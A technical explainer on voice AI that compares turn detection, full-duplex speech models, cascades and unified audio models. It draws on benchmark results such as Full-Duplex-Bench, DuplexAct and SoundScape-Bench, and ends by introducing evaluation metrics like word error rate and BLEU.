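| Silence required, ms | Turns cut off | Delay added to every reply, ms |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 89% | 200 |
| 500 | 60% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 4% | 2,000 |

No row is good enough for natural conversation, so a detector has to use more than silence. If someone says "I'd like a table for" and stops, the sentence is unfinished, so a detector that uses the words can wait two seconds. After "I'd like a table for four", it can respond almost at once. Other detectors use intonation, or predict upcoming voice activity from both speakers' audio. *TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems, from fixed rules to detectors that use the meaning of the words.

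Background voices add another difficulty. Modern detectors detect voices, not just loudness, so they can ignore a humming fridge. But the radio singer and the child in the kitchen recording also have voices, and a detector that can't tell them from the user's may never register silence.

### Why simultaneous translation is easier

Simultaneous translation also has to produce speech before the speaker has finished. Its main decision is how much more to listen to before translating the next piece. One simple policy waits for k words and then produces one word for each new word it receives, so translated word t comes out after

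min(k + t − 1, N)

words of a sentence with N words. The German sentence "Ich habe den Ofen ausgeschaltet" means "I turned off the oven", but its main verb comes last. With k = 3, the system has to produce "turned" after hearing "Ofen", before the verb arrives. With k = 4, it can wait for the verb, but every other sentence will be a word later too.

This is a difficult trade-off, but the speaker supplies the content, so the translator doesn't have to think of a reply or decide whether the speaker wants one. Users also expect the translation to overlap with the original, so starting at a bad time may produce an awkward sentence but doesn't interrupt the speaker. Some companies treat translation and conversation as separate tasks. ByteDance Seed, the research group of TikTok's owner, lists its interpreting model separately from its conversational one. One model can also do both, and OpenAI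 includes live translation among GPT-Live's abilities.

### Three generations of ChatGPT's voice mode

ChatGPT has used three designs for spoken conversation. Standard Voice Mode was a cascade. Advanced Voice Mode used one audio language model to take in and produce speech, but it was still turn-based, so it waited for the user's turn to end before answering. OpenAI says that a brief pause or background noise could make it treat the turn as over too early. GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it listens and speaks at the same time.

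The communications company Agora tested all three on an iPhone the day after GPT-Live's launch (*OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It*, 2026). Its engineers played prerecorded English speech through an artificial mouth and took the timings from recordings of both sides, with 30 trials per condition.

| Measure | Standard (cascade) | Advanced (turn-based) | GPT-Live (full-duplex) |
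|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delay before the first sound | about 5 s | about 1.3 s | about 1.1 s |
| Time to stop when the user interrupts | – | about 0.9 s | about 1.4 s |
| Stopped for background speech | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Answered speech meant for someone else | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

GPT-Live was more consistent than Advanced Voice Mode, but only slightly faster. Nine in ten of GPT-Live's replies arrived within about 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for Advanced Voice Mode. However, GPT-Live's first sound may only be "let me check that", with the real answer coming later. GPT-Live is also slower to stop speaking but resists background speech, probably because it waits for more evidence before stopping.

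Agora sells network services for voice agents, so it benefits from drawing attention to these delays. It also tested only one phone in one place. Standard Voice Mode is a poor example of what a modern cascade can do, since a five-second delay is longer than even the slower illustrative budget above.

### Moshi's parallel streams

Moshi, an open model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, works without a turn detector. It represents a conversation as two parallel streams of codec tokens, one for the user's voice and one for its own. Its codec produces 12.5 frames a second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. Each frame in each stream has eight tokens, one semantic and seven acoustic.

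At every step, Moshi predicts its own eight tokens and a text token for what it is saying:

p(w_t, a_t | w_(<t), a_(<t), u_(<t)).

Here w is Moshi's text, a is its audio, u is the user's audio, and "<t" means everything before step t. The text helps Moshi produce sensible sentences. The user's tokens keep arriving from the microphone whether or not Moshi is speaking.

An invented exchange might look like this:

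| User's stream | Moshi's stream |
|---|---|
| "I think I left the oven on," | Silence |
| "or maybe it was the grill," | "Mhm" |
| "so should I go back?" | Silence |
| Silence | "Yes, it's safer to" |
| "Okay, I'm going" | Silence |

The model can predict silence as it does any other sound, so it needs no separate component to determine whose turn it is to speak. It also needs no special treatment for overlaps and backchannels, as long as the training data contain them.

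The disadvantage is that the same model has to work out what to say in 80-millisecond steps. On a test of spoken reasoning, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives Moshi 4.4%, while several current systems score above 95%. Moshi's age and size explain part of that gap, but newer full-duplex systems often pass difficult questions to another model.

### How GPT-Live keeps talking

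OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT on July 8, 2026. Its voice model takes in audio continuously and decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes searches and harder questions to a slower model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and can keep talking while that model works.

*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI engineered its system for live conversation. An ordinary language model receives a request, replies and stops, so a small delay does little harm. A voice model that runs for the whole call has to deliver every frame of audio on time, because a late frame causes an audible gap. OpenAI therefore put audio on a separate path from searches and other tools, so that a slow search delays only its own result.

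In a long call, the record of the conversation eventually becomes too long for the model. Shortening the record forces the model to process it all again, which would cause a pause. To avoid this, the system gives the shortened record to a second copy of the model while the first keeps talking, then switches to the second copy once it has caught up.

When a call starts, OpenAI's system also opens a session with the slower model and has it process the initial context, so less work remains when the first difficult question arrives.

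The audio path no longer uses turns, but ChatGPT's chat window, usage analysis and parts of its safety system still need separate messages, so a server has to rebuild those messages from overlapping speech. Suppose a user says "I need to move my appointment", GPT-Live says "mm-hm", and the user adds "from Tuesday to Friday". A useful transcript would show one message from the user instead of three fragments.

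The server uses partial transcripts and timing to estimate who has the turn. The newest message is provisional, so the server may still change its text, timing or speaker. Once someone has kept the turn for long enough, the server makes the message final. The chat window can show the provisional version, but the permanent log stores only the final one.

Deciding too early breaks the transcript into fragments, and deciding too late delays every feature that needs the transcript. A silence detector faces the same trade-off, but here a mistake no longer cuts the user off. It can still leave a safety system that relies on these messages with late or wrong text.

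### Seeduplex, PersonaPlex and Gemini Live

ByteDance introduced a full-duplex model, Seeduplex, in its widely used Doubao app three months before GPT-Live launched. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) reports that Seeduplex replied too early 40% less often than the company's previous turn-based model, while cutting the delay before replies by about 250 milliseconds. This suggests that better detection of when a speaker has finished can reduce both premature replies and delay. Seeduplex also halved false responses and false interruptions in noisy conditions.

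In its own evaluation, ByteDance found that Seeduplex handled interruptions slightly better than people did in comparable conversations, but was still considerably behind them in overall fluency. ByteDance planned to add backchannels in later versions, so a full-duplex model doesn't necessarily produce them. In August, ByteDance added SeedRealtime, which also takes in video (Yicai Global, 2026).

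Earlier full-duplex models had one fixed voice and role. Nvidia's *PersonaPlex* (2026) lets a developer choose both. The developer describes the role, such as a bank's customer service agent, in text and supplies a short recording of the voice. Nvidia trained the model on conversations that language models wrote and speech synthesisers read aloud.

*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced Google's current models on September 15. The Extended Thinking version spends longer on reasoning. Both models accept audio while they speak, but Google's *Live API capabilities guide* still describes a voice activity detector. When the detector picks up an interruption, the server cancels the rest of the reply and keeps only the part it has already sent. A server can send audio faster than a phone plays it, so the model's record of the conversation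 may include words the user never heard.

Developers can adjust the detector's sensitivity and how much silence it requires. A code sample in Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice* sets the silence to 100 milliseconds, shorter than the silence in some consonants. The sample also sets low sensitivity to the end of speech, so the detector may cut people off less often than the short silence alone would make it.

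Researchers nonetheless often describe both Gemini Live and GPT-Realtime, the OpenAI model that developers used before GPT-Live, as full-duplex. The label can mean simply that sound travels both ways at once, or that the model itself controls the timing, so two "full-duplex" systems may work very differently.

### What Full-Duplex-Bench measures

Full-Duplex-Bench is the most common test of these abilities. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns that it is unrelated to another series called FD-Bench. The first version has 727 recordings, and *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) gives the breakdown:

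| Situation | Recordings | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses in the middle of a turn | 353 | Stay silent |
| The user talks at length | 55 | Give backchannels without taking the turn |
| The user finishes | 119 | Take the turn |
| The user interrupts | 200 | Respond to the interruption |

The main measure is the share of recordings in which the model takes the turn. This share should be low in the first two situations and high in the others. A model that never speaks would therefore score perfectly on pauses but fail whenever it should respond. For backchannels, the benchmark also compares the model's timing with that of human listeners.

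*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) adds tests in which other speech overlaps with the model's own. This speech may be an interruption, a backchannel, the user talking to someone else, or background speech. The benchmark records whether the model responds or carries on, and how quickly it stops talking.

These tests consist of short, fixed recordings, mostly in English. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations by using an automated examiner that talks to the model over several turns. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that this examiner is a commercial voice model, GPT-Realtime, which makes the results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what GPT-Realtime can do.

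### OpenAI's 30-point gain

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. Artificial Analysis independently found a much smaller difference. Its conversational behaviour score is a weighted average of results for pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, using parts of the first two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench.

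| System | Conversational behaviour | Spoken reasoning | Time to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 98.9% | 99.7% | 8.83 s |
| GPT-Live-1, with Sol | 97.3% | 89.0% | 1.24 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 91.7% | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | 95.7% | 95.8% | 1.21 s |
| GPT-Live-1, with Astra | 94.9% | 90.1% | 1.34 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, minimal effort | 92.7% | 86.8% | 0.97 s |
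| PersonaPlex | 91.0% | 19.1% | – |
| Moshi | 61.0% | 4.4% | – |

Sol and Astra are the OpenAI models that GPT-Live-1 delegated to. Depending on the settings, GPT-Live-1 scored from 0.8 points below GPT-Realtime-2.1 to 4.6 points above it. A model that starts at 92.7% can't gain 30 points, so OpenAI must have used different parts of the benchmark or scored them differently. OpenAI mentions large gains in how quickly the model takes its turn, which may partly explain the difference.

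The high scores also don't guarantee a pleasant conversation. StepAudio 3 has the best score for conversational behaviour, but it took almost nine seconds to make a sound on the reasoning test.

GPT-Live-1 had a clearer advantage in simulated customer service calls, where it completed 74.5% of tasks with Astra, compared with 45.7% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort. The comparison isn't entirely equal because Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Live-1 extra instructions to delegate and used a different setting for its simulated caller.

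### Harder tests of timing

Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, found much larger weaknesses with 4,691 test cases, just over half of them from real conversations. They tested 14 models, but not GPT-Live. These are the percentages of cases in which some of them took the right immediate action:

| Model | Wait while the user pauses | Reply at the right time | Give a backchannel | Stop when interrupted |
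|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 99.8 | 27.5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 98.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 89.3 | 41.3 | 3.8 | 100 |
| Moshi | 82.2 | 36.2 | 6.2 | 98.0 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 51.7 | 65.2 | 31.0 | 95.1 |

The three commercial models are good at staying silent and stopping, but rarely join in at the right moment. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model whose training included backchannels, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Across all the models, replies came at the right time in 60.9% of cases that called for a delayed start, but in only 8.0% of cases that called for an immediate one.

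GPT-Realtime-2.1 can score 95.7% on Full-Duplex-Bench and 27.5% on *DuplexAct* because the first mainly measures whether the model takes the turn at all, while the second requires it to start within a set interval.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether the models' next words made sense. Sometimes a listener's brief reaction means the speaker should go on but keep it short. The models usually kept talking in these cases, but they shortened what they were saying only 4.5% of the times they did so. GPT-5.4 judged these continuations, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement.

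In other cases the model was supposed to interrupt, sometimes for safety reasons at home or in a car. The four commercial models did so at most 8.8% of the time. Moshi interrupted 67.5% of the time, but none of its interruptions served their purpose. An assistant trained mainly to ignore background noise and wait for the user may stay silent when it should interrupt, such as when a smoke alarm goes off.

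### Why suitable recordings are scarce

A model like Moshi needs to learn from recordings with one channel per speaker. Podcasts and films contain a lot of conversation, but the voices are usually mixed into a single track. Separation software can estimate each speaker's part, but it tends to make the most mistakes when speakers overlap, and those are the moments the model most needs to learn from.

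Telephone and video calls are better because each person has their own microphone. But they are private, so researchers usually need to recruit people and get their consent. The recordings also contain few of the most useful moments, such as overlapping speech. At the rate Levinson and Torreira found, 38 hours of calls would include less than an hour and a half of overlap.

Recordings labelled for turns and backchannels are even scarcer. *TurnBench* notes that the large collections lack these labels and that each labelled collection covers only one kind of conversation. This matters because people behave differently in meetings, interviews and chats between friends.

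Synthetic dialogues, like the ones Nvidia used for PersonaPlex, can cover any subject and keep the speakers on completely separate channels. But a script or a program decides where the pauses and overlaps go, so a model trained on them may learn how the designer expects people to talk. Dong and colleagues wanted natural test cases, but they had to synthesise 2,160 of their test cases because some situations were too rare in real recordings.

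### When a cascade is still the better choice

A cascade with a good turn detector still has practical advantages, especially for businesses. Its reply exists as text before the caller hears it, so a bank can check that the assistant is quoting the right interest rate. A full-duplex model may already be speaking when a problem appears, so OpenAI built safeguards that can redirect or end a conversation while GPT-Live is talking.

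Logging is also simpler in a cascade, because the transcript is exactly what the language model received. An engineer can see whether a mistake came from the recogniser or the language model. If a separate recogniser transcribes the speech for an audio model, the transcript may differ from what the model responds to. Parloa's *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* reports that GPT-Realtime provided no direct transcript of the caller's words in the company's tests. GPT-Live-1 provided one, and in English and German tests with spoken codes, the transcript matched what the model passed on to other software.

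A company can also choose each part of a cascade separately, such as a recogniser that works well for Greek or a language model that runs on the company's own computers. GPT-Live-1 offers some of this freedom, because developers can connect it to another company's language model and use explicit turns if their software needs them. But OpenAI's model still does the listening and speaking. It costs $0.05 a minute, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* states that the model behind it costs extra.

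However, developers have to make the parts of a cascade work together, including when a caller interrupts halfway through a reply. One customer quoted by OpenAI removed 23,000 lines of code by switching to GPT-Live-1. Speak, a language-learning company, found that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI chose these examples for its launch, but Speak's result is plausible because learners pause often and silence detectors handle pauses badly. For a bank's telephone line, where a wrong answer does more harm than a late one, a cascade with a patient turn detector is still a sensible choice.

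## Choosing between one model and several specialists

A bank's telephone line only has to handle speech. A product that must also detect alarms, answer questions about music and generate sound effects needs either one model that does all of this or several specialised models and a way to connect them.

### Three ways to connect the parts

One option is to train a single language model on text and every kind of audio. An encoder turns the audio into vectors for the model, which outputs both words and codec tokens. The strongest argument for this design is that the model can combine sounds before they are turned into text. In the kitchen recording, the same network receives the alarm and the woman's question, and can use one to interpret the other.

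Another option is to connect several encoders to one language model. SALMONN, from 2023, combines Whisper's encoder with BEATs, an encoder trained on general sound. Using both makes sense because, as the MAEB results showed, encoders that are good with words are often poor with environmental sound and vice versa. But if each encoder produces 25 vectors a second, a 30-second clip gives 750 from each. Placing one set after the other doubles the language model's input to 1,500 vectors. Merging them in pairs keeps it at 750, but the two sets must line up in time.

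An orchestrator is a language model that calls separate recognisers and generators as tools. AudioGPT is an early example, and GPT-Live does something similar when it passes hard questions to another model. Like a cascade, an orchestrator lets developers choose, replace and check each tool separately. The cascades on the *AHELM* leaderboard showed that even a plain transcript can work well.

| Design | What passes between the parts | What gets lost | Main cost | How errors show |
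|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Vectors in, text and codec tokens out | Whatever the encoder drops | Training everything together | A wrong answer with no visible cause |
| Several encoders | Two or more sets of vectors | Whatever all the encoders drop or the language model ignores | Running every encoder on every recording | A wrong answer, though engineers can test each encoder alone |
| Orchestrator | Text, times and sound files | Anything that no tool reports | Delay and computation for each call | Often in a tool's output, unless the tool left something out |

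Some developers retrain one encoder instead of using several. Nvidia's AF-Whisper has the same architecture as Whisper but was trained on music and other sounds as well as speech. It is hard to say whether this works better than using two encoders without a comparison that keeps the language model and training data the same.

### Why learning one skill can damage another

A single model stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on audio can make it worse at text. Researchers call this interference. Let θ stand for the weights and g for a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. A training step on audio moves the weights a small distance η against the audio gradient, which changes the text loss to approximately

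L_text(θ − η · g_audio) ≈ L_text(θ) − η · (g_text · g_audio).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the audio step also improves text, but if they conflict, the product is negative and text gets worse. For example, in a model with two weights, if g_text = (1, −2) and g_audio = (3, 2), the product is 3 − 4 = −1, so the text loss rises by η.

The usual remedy is to mix text into the audio training. If text has a share w of each step, the text loss changes by

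−η · [w · 5 + (1 − w) · (−1)] = −η · (6w − 1),

where 5 is the squared length of g_text. The text loss therefore falls if text makes up more than a sixth of the mixture. A model that is already good at text has a much smaller text gradient, so it needs a larger share of text to offset the same conflict. In practice, developers find the right share by experiment.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, compared two audio models with the text models they came from. Qwen3-Omni is Alibaba's, and Audex is the Nvidia team's own model, released in July 2026. Scores are percentages:

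| Text test | Qwen3 | Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Audex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 85.0 | 73.7 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 66.0 | 59.2 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 91.4 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 62.2 | 52.4 | 82.9 | 77.8 |

Qwen3-Omni lost 11 points in mathematics, while Audex lost only one. Qwen3-Omni also takes in images and video, so audio may not be the only cause of its losses. Audex also showed some interference. It lost 5 points on following instructions, and its success at finding facts in a text of a million tokens fell from 99.0% to 83.4%.

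### How Audex keeps its text skills

Audex has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. AF-Whisper supplies its input at 25 vectors a second. Kong and colleagues added codec tokens to the language model's vocabulary for output.

Even this unified model treats speech and other sounds differently. It generates speech with one codec at 50 tokens a second and everything else with another at 200. A separate network then improves the non-speech output and raises its sampling rate from 16 to 48 kHz.

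Most of the training data is text:

| Training data | Hours of audio | Tokens, billions | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | – | 303.0 | 63% |
| Reading text aloud | 421,000 | 81.0 | 17% |
| Questions about audio | 308,000 | 29.9 | 6% |
| Generating sound and music | 34,000 | 24.7 | 5% |
| Speech recognition | 201,000 | 22.5 | 5% |
| Speech translation | 128,000 | 16.8 | 4% |

The training had five stages:

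1. The team took a version of Nemotron-Cascade-2 that had finished its supervised training on text but not its reinforcement learning.
2. They trained only the new parts, which were the layers connecting the encoder and the vectors for the audio tokens.
3. They trained the language model to generate speech and other sounds, with text making up 59% of the mixture.
4. They added recognition, translation and questions about audio, and raised the share of text to 69%.
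5. They ran reinforcement learning on text alone.

The ablations show how easily text skills suffer. When the team also updated the vectors for ordinary words in stage 2, the model scored 71.8% on AIME 2025 after that stage instead of 93.2%, even though the rest of the language model was unchanged. In stage 4, reducing the text share from 69% to 56% clearly lowered the text scores.

The team also tried combining all the supervised training in one stage. When text made up 75% of the training mixture, the text scores collapsed a little over halfway through, and again when the team restarted from an earlier point with different random seeds. Raising the share of text to 88% mostly prevented this. The resulting model was about equal to the one trained in stages on most other tests, but it found only 6.0% of the facts hidden in texts of 256,000 tokens, compared with 99.3% for the model trained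 in stages. The order of training can therefore matter as much as the mixture.

The last training stage raised Audex's instruction-following score from 52.4% to 77.8%, so Audex keeps its text skills partly because it gets much of its text training after it has learned audio. This stage made generated sound effects and music slightly worse by the team's own measure, but it hardly affected the recognition of clean speech.

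Interference between kinds of audio was less consistent. Adding the listening tasks in stage 4 improved music generation but slightly worsened sound-effect generation, though the improvement may have come from the extra training on generation.

### Audex against specialists

Audex is competitive with specialised models, but it doesn't replace all of them. The table below compares it with the best specialist that Kong and colleagues list for each task. The distance in the last two rows measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones. Lower is better in every row.

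| Task | Audex | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising varied English speech, word error rate | 6.8% | 5.6% (Canary-Qwen) |
| Recognising read English with added noise, word error rate | 2.9% | 3.5% (Whisper) |
| Reading text aloud in a given voice, word error rate | 2.1% | 1.8% (F5 TTS) |
| Generating everyday sounds, distance | 66.9 | 75.1 (UALM-Gen) |
| Generating music, distance | 62.7 | 40.5 (Magenta RealTime) |

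The first row contradicts the paper's claim of state-of-the-art speech recognition, which rests partly on a comparison with the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni. That version has an error rate of 8.0%, while the ordinary version gets 5.7% and Canary-Qwen, with 2.5 billion parameters, does better still. For generation, Audex works best at a fixed length of ten seconds, so it can't replace a song generator.

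On questions about audio, Audex scored 75.6% on MMAU, close to the leading open models, but only 63.2% on the harder MMAR, where Step-Audio-R1.1 scored 69.8%. It scored 95.0% on judging whether a description follows from a recording, far better than most rivals. The training data probably explains this result, because Audex uses Audio Flamingo 3's encoder and much of the same kind of training data, and that model scores about 94% on the same test.

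Audex also resembles a cascade in two ways. For translation, it writes a transcript in the original language before the English. For spoken conversation, the team ran the same model three times: to transcribe the question, work out an answer and read it aloud. This method scored 90.0% on a test of spoken reasoning, but as with separate models, anything the transcript leaves out is lost.

### Captions between listening and answering

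*Bagpiper* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write out its intermediate step as a "rich caption", a long description of the words, voices, music and other sounds in a clip. To answer a question, the model writes a caption, reasons about it and then replies. To generate sound, it turns the request into a caption and then the caption into codec tokens.

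For pre-training, the team used an audio captioner from Alibaba to describe 422 million clips of up to 30 seconds. It then used 300 billion tokens from a filtered set for turning captions into audio and 150 billion for the reverse, plus 150 billion tokens of plain text. Interference was mild, with scores falling from 76.1% to 74.3% on general knowledge and from 89.8% to 88.2% on school mathematics, while rising from 39.3% to 41.9% on a science test.

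Captions help engineers locate errors. When Tian and colleagues corrected the transcribed words in the captions for 333 questions about speech, accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.0% (two more correct answers), so most of the mistakes must have had another cause. When Bagpiper read sentences aloud, the error rate was 0.2% for the requested words in its captions and 2.7% in the finished speech, so most of the errors came from turning captions into sound.

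Bagpiper's generation results show that a generalist is most useful when the prompt calls for speech. Two AI judges compared it with TangoFlux, a specialised sound generator, on the same 15-word prompts. Gemini 3 Pro preferred Bagpiper for 98.5% of the speech prompts and 81.3% of the music prompts. For sound effects, Gemini 3 Pro preferred it for only 47.7% of prompts and GPT-4o for 40.5%. Bagpiper's big advantage is that it can combine clear speech with other sounds, which TangoFlux can't.

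If captions work so well, a developer might use one model to write them and another to answer. Two studies tested this and got opposite results. Ghosh, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Flamingo Next*, gave captions from their model to GPT-5.2, which had no access to the audio. Tian and colleagues gave captions from Alibaba's captioner to Qwen3-8B. These are the percentages correct:

| System | MMAU | MMAR |
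|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next, answering directly | 74.2 | 59.7 |
| Audio Flamingo Next's captions, read by GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Bagpiper, writing captions and answering | 73.1 | 57.0 |
| Alibaba's captions, read by Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 56.3 |

The most likely explanation is the strength of the model that reads the captions. GPT-5.2 reasons much better than the 7-billion-parameter model inside Audio Flamingo Next, and this better reasoning can make up for details missing from the captions. Qwen3-8B has no such advantage over Bagpiper, which was trained on captions and can still use the audio after writing a caption. Splitting the work therefore makes most sense when the second model is much more capable than the first.

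Audio Flamingo Next, released by Nvidia and the University of Maryland in April 2026, mixes the two designs. One encoder and one language model handle all listening, but a separate synthesiser turns the language model's text into speech. The training data covers about a million hours, and the maximum clip length increased from 30 seconds to 30 minutes during training. Like Music Flamingo, the model receives a timestamp with each piece of audio, and a reasoning version was trained to cite timestamps as it works through a question.

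On a test of long recordings, Audio Flamingo Next scored 73.9, against 60.4 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MMAU-Pro, the basic version scored 56.9%, slightly below Gemini's 57.4%, although the paper's text says it surpassed Gemini. The reasoning version did surpass Gemini, with 58.7%.

### A pipeline of specialists on 200 soundscapes

LAION's *SoundScape-Bench* directly compares pipelines with audio models. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, made 200 clips by layering speech in several languages, music, sound effects and vocal noises such as laughs. A system has to list every event with its times and a description, and transcribe any speech. For sounds other than speech, the score is

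timing overlap × similarity of the descriptions.

In the earlier example of a kitchen alarm reported two seconds late, the overlap was 0.86, so a description with a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.86 × 0.7, or about 0.60. For speech, word accuracy makes up half of the second factor.

LAION's pipelines use separate models to identify speakers, transcribe words and describe sounds, and a language model merges the results.

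| System | Score | Timing overlap | Word error rate | Invented events | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.297 | 0.615 | 72% | 23% | 0.270 |
| Specialists + Gemma-4-12B, text only | 0.253 | 0.515 | 59% | 43% | 0.149 |
| Specialists + MOSS-8B, experimental | 0.236 | 0.457 | 65% | 27% | 0.191 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.212 | 0.450 | 66% | 33% | 0.172 |
| Specialists + MOSS-8B, three recognisers | 0.196 | 0.388 | 66% | 32% | 0.145 |
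| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 0.097 | 0.223 | 61% | 36% | 0.097 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, mainly because of its timing and its descriptions of music and sound effects. The best pipeline made fewer mistakes with words and described tone of voice better. But the main score averages over the real events and doesn't count invented ones, which favours systems that list many events. The pipeline with Gemma reported an average of 9.2 events per clip, when the actual average was 4.0. On F1, which penalises invented events, this pipeline falls below Gemini 3 Flash.

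Adding specialists didn't reliably help. When LAION added another sound detector and a music detector to the experimental pipeline, the score fell from 0.236 to 0.226. Each tool adds false alarms, which the merging model has to separate from correct detections. LAION had an incentive to choose good settings for its own pipelines, which makes Gemini's lead more convincing.

### Where small specialists still win

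*Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) covers eight kinds of task, chosen for uses such as voice search and wildlife monitoring. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (May 2026), Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues tested Google's and OpenAI's models on it and found that neither direct audio nor cascades were clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions slightly better from Whisper's transcripts (0.587) than from audio (0.558). Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well from audio (0.588) and perfect transcripts (0.589).

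Which model does better on everyday sounds depends on the measure. CLAP, a much smaller model, had a mean average precision of 43.2%, compared with 24.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini had the higher F1 score, at 47.7% compared with 18.3%. CLAP gives every possible label a score, which makes it good at ranking clips, while Gemini is better at selecting which labels to report. Ranking matters more for an alarm detector with an adjustable threshold.

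The language models were clearly weak at timing. In a test of finding the most informative words in a question and their exact times, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.007 on timing and Whisper scored 0.407. Whisper had an advantage because it produced the reference times, but ElevenLabs' recogniser still scored 0.135 without that advantage.

Replacing audio with a transcript from a separate recogniser saves almost no money when the model must also read a lot of text. Allauzen and colleagues estimate that Gemini 3 Flash costs about 0.016 cents to transcribe a four-second question, but about 2 cents to answer one using 40,000 tokens of documents. The study used mainly the cheaper models of each family, so it provides little evidence about the best ones.

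### Speaking well and listening poorly

*VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 10,497 examples, mostly with spoken questions, and 20 of the models scored higher on speaking than on listening. The listening tasks cover questions about speech, music and other sounds. The speaking tasks cover things like general conversation, reasoning and safety, so a good language model can do well on them without understanding any sound except words.

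The score multiplies the quality of the content, the naturalness of the voice and the match between the spoken and written answers. The model speaks its answers even to listening questions, so a poor voice also lowers its score for understanding. The two scores also come from different questions, so the size of the gap between them means little.

Between the smallest version of LLaMA-Omni2 (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (32 billion), the speaking score rose from 8.3 to 39.4, but the listening score rose only from 7.9 to 16.0. The largest version scored 4.4 on music. Step-Audio-2-mini, a much smaller model from another family, scored 40.1 on listening. Wang and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the bottleneck. Training data could also explain the difference, but a larger language model alone was not enough to make LLaMA-Omni2 good at listening. All these models are from 2025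 or earlier.

### Which design suits which job

No single design is best in all these comparisons. Google still gives its music generator, Lyria, a separate name from Gemini's audio features, which fits the evidence that complete songs need a dedicated model. But the separate names are only weak evidence of separate networks, since a company's product names don't have to correspond to its networks.

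For most products, the choice depends on how quickly the system must respond, how much it runs and whether someone needs to check or edit the intermediate steps. These are reasonable starting points:

| Job | Design to try first | Delay | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating recorded speech | Recogniser, translator and synthesiser | Rarely matters | Low | High, because people can correct the text |
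| Casual spoken conversation | One audio model, with a text model for hard questions | About a second | High, because the model runs throughout the call | Limited, because speech may start before a check finishes |
| Quoting a bank's interest rates | Cascade with a patient turn detector | A short wait is acceptable | Moderate | High, because software can check the reply first |
| Detecting a smoke alarm all day | Small sound classifier | Must be short | Low | High, through an adjustable threshold |
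| Working out what is wrong in a kitchen | One strong audio model, plus a recogniser if exact words matter | A few seconds | Moderate | Limited, because the reasons for an answer are hard to check |
| Indexing long recordings | Specialists for words, speakers and times, with a language model to merge them | Rarely matters | Moderate | High, because each entry has a source |
| Making a complete song | Dedicated music generator | Up to minutes | High | Best with editable lyrics or a score |
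| Making a short scene with speech and effects | One general generator, or separate tracks for editing | Seconds to minutes | Moderate | Higher with separate tracks |

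## Testing whether the system hears and how good its output is

Developers usually test speech translation systems by comparing the output with a human-written reference. This works well when all good outputs are similar, which is mostly true of transcripts and often true of translations. Good descriptions of the same sound can differ much more, and a piece of generated music may have no reference.

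### From one right answer to many

If someone says "did you turn off the oven" and the recogniser writes "did you turn on oven", it has substituted one word, deleted another and inserted none. Dividing those two errors by the six words spoken gives a word error rate of 33%. The measure ignores how much each mistake matters. "Did you turn off an oven" and "did you turn on the oven" both score 17%, though only the second reverses the meaning. But people rarely disagree about which words are wrong.

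Translation allows more freedom. BLEU, the score based on shared word sequences, uses sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and B is a penalty for output that is too short.

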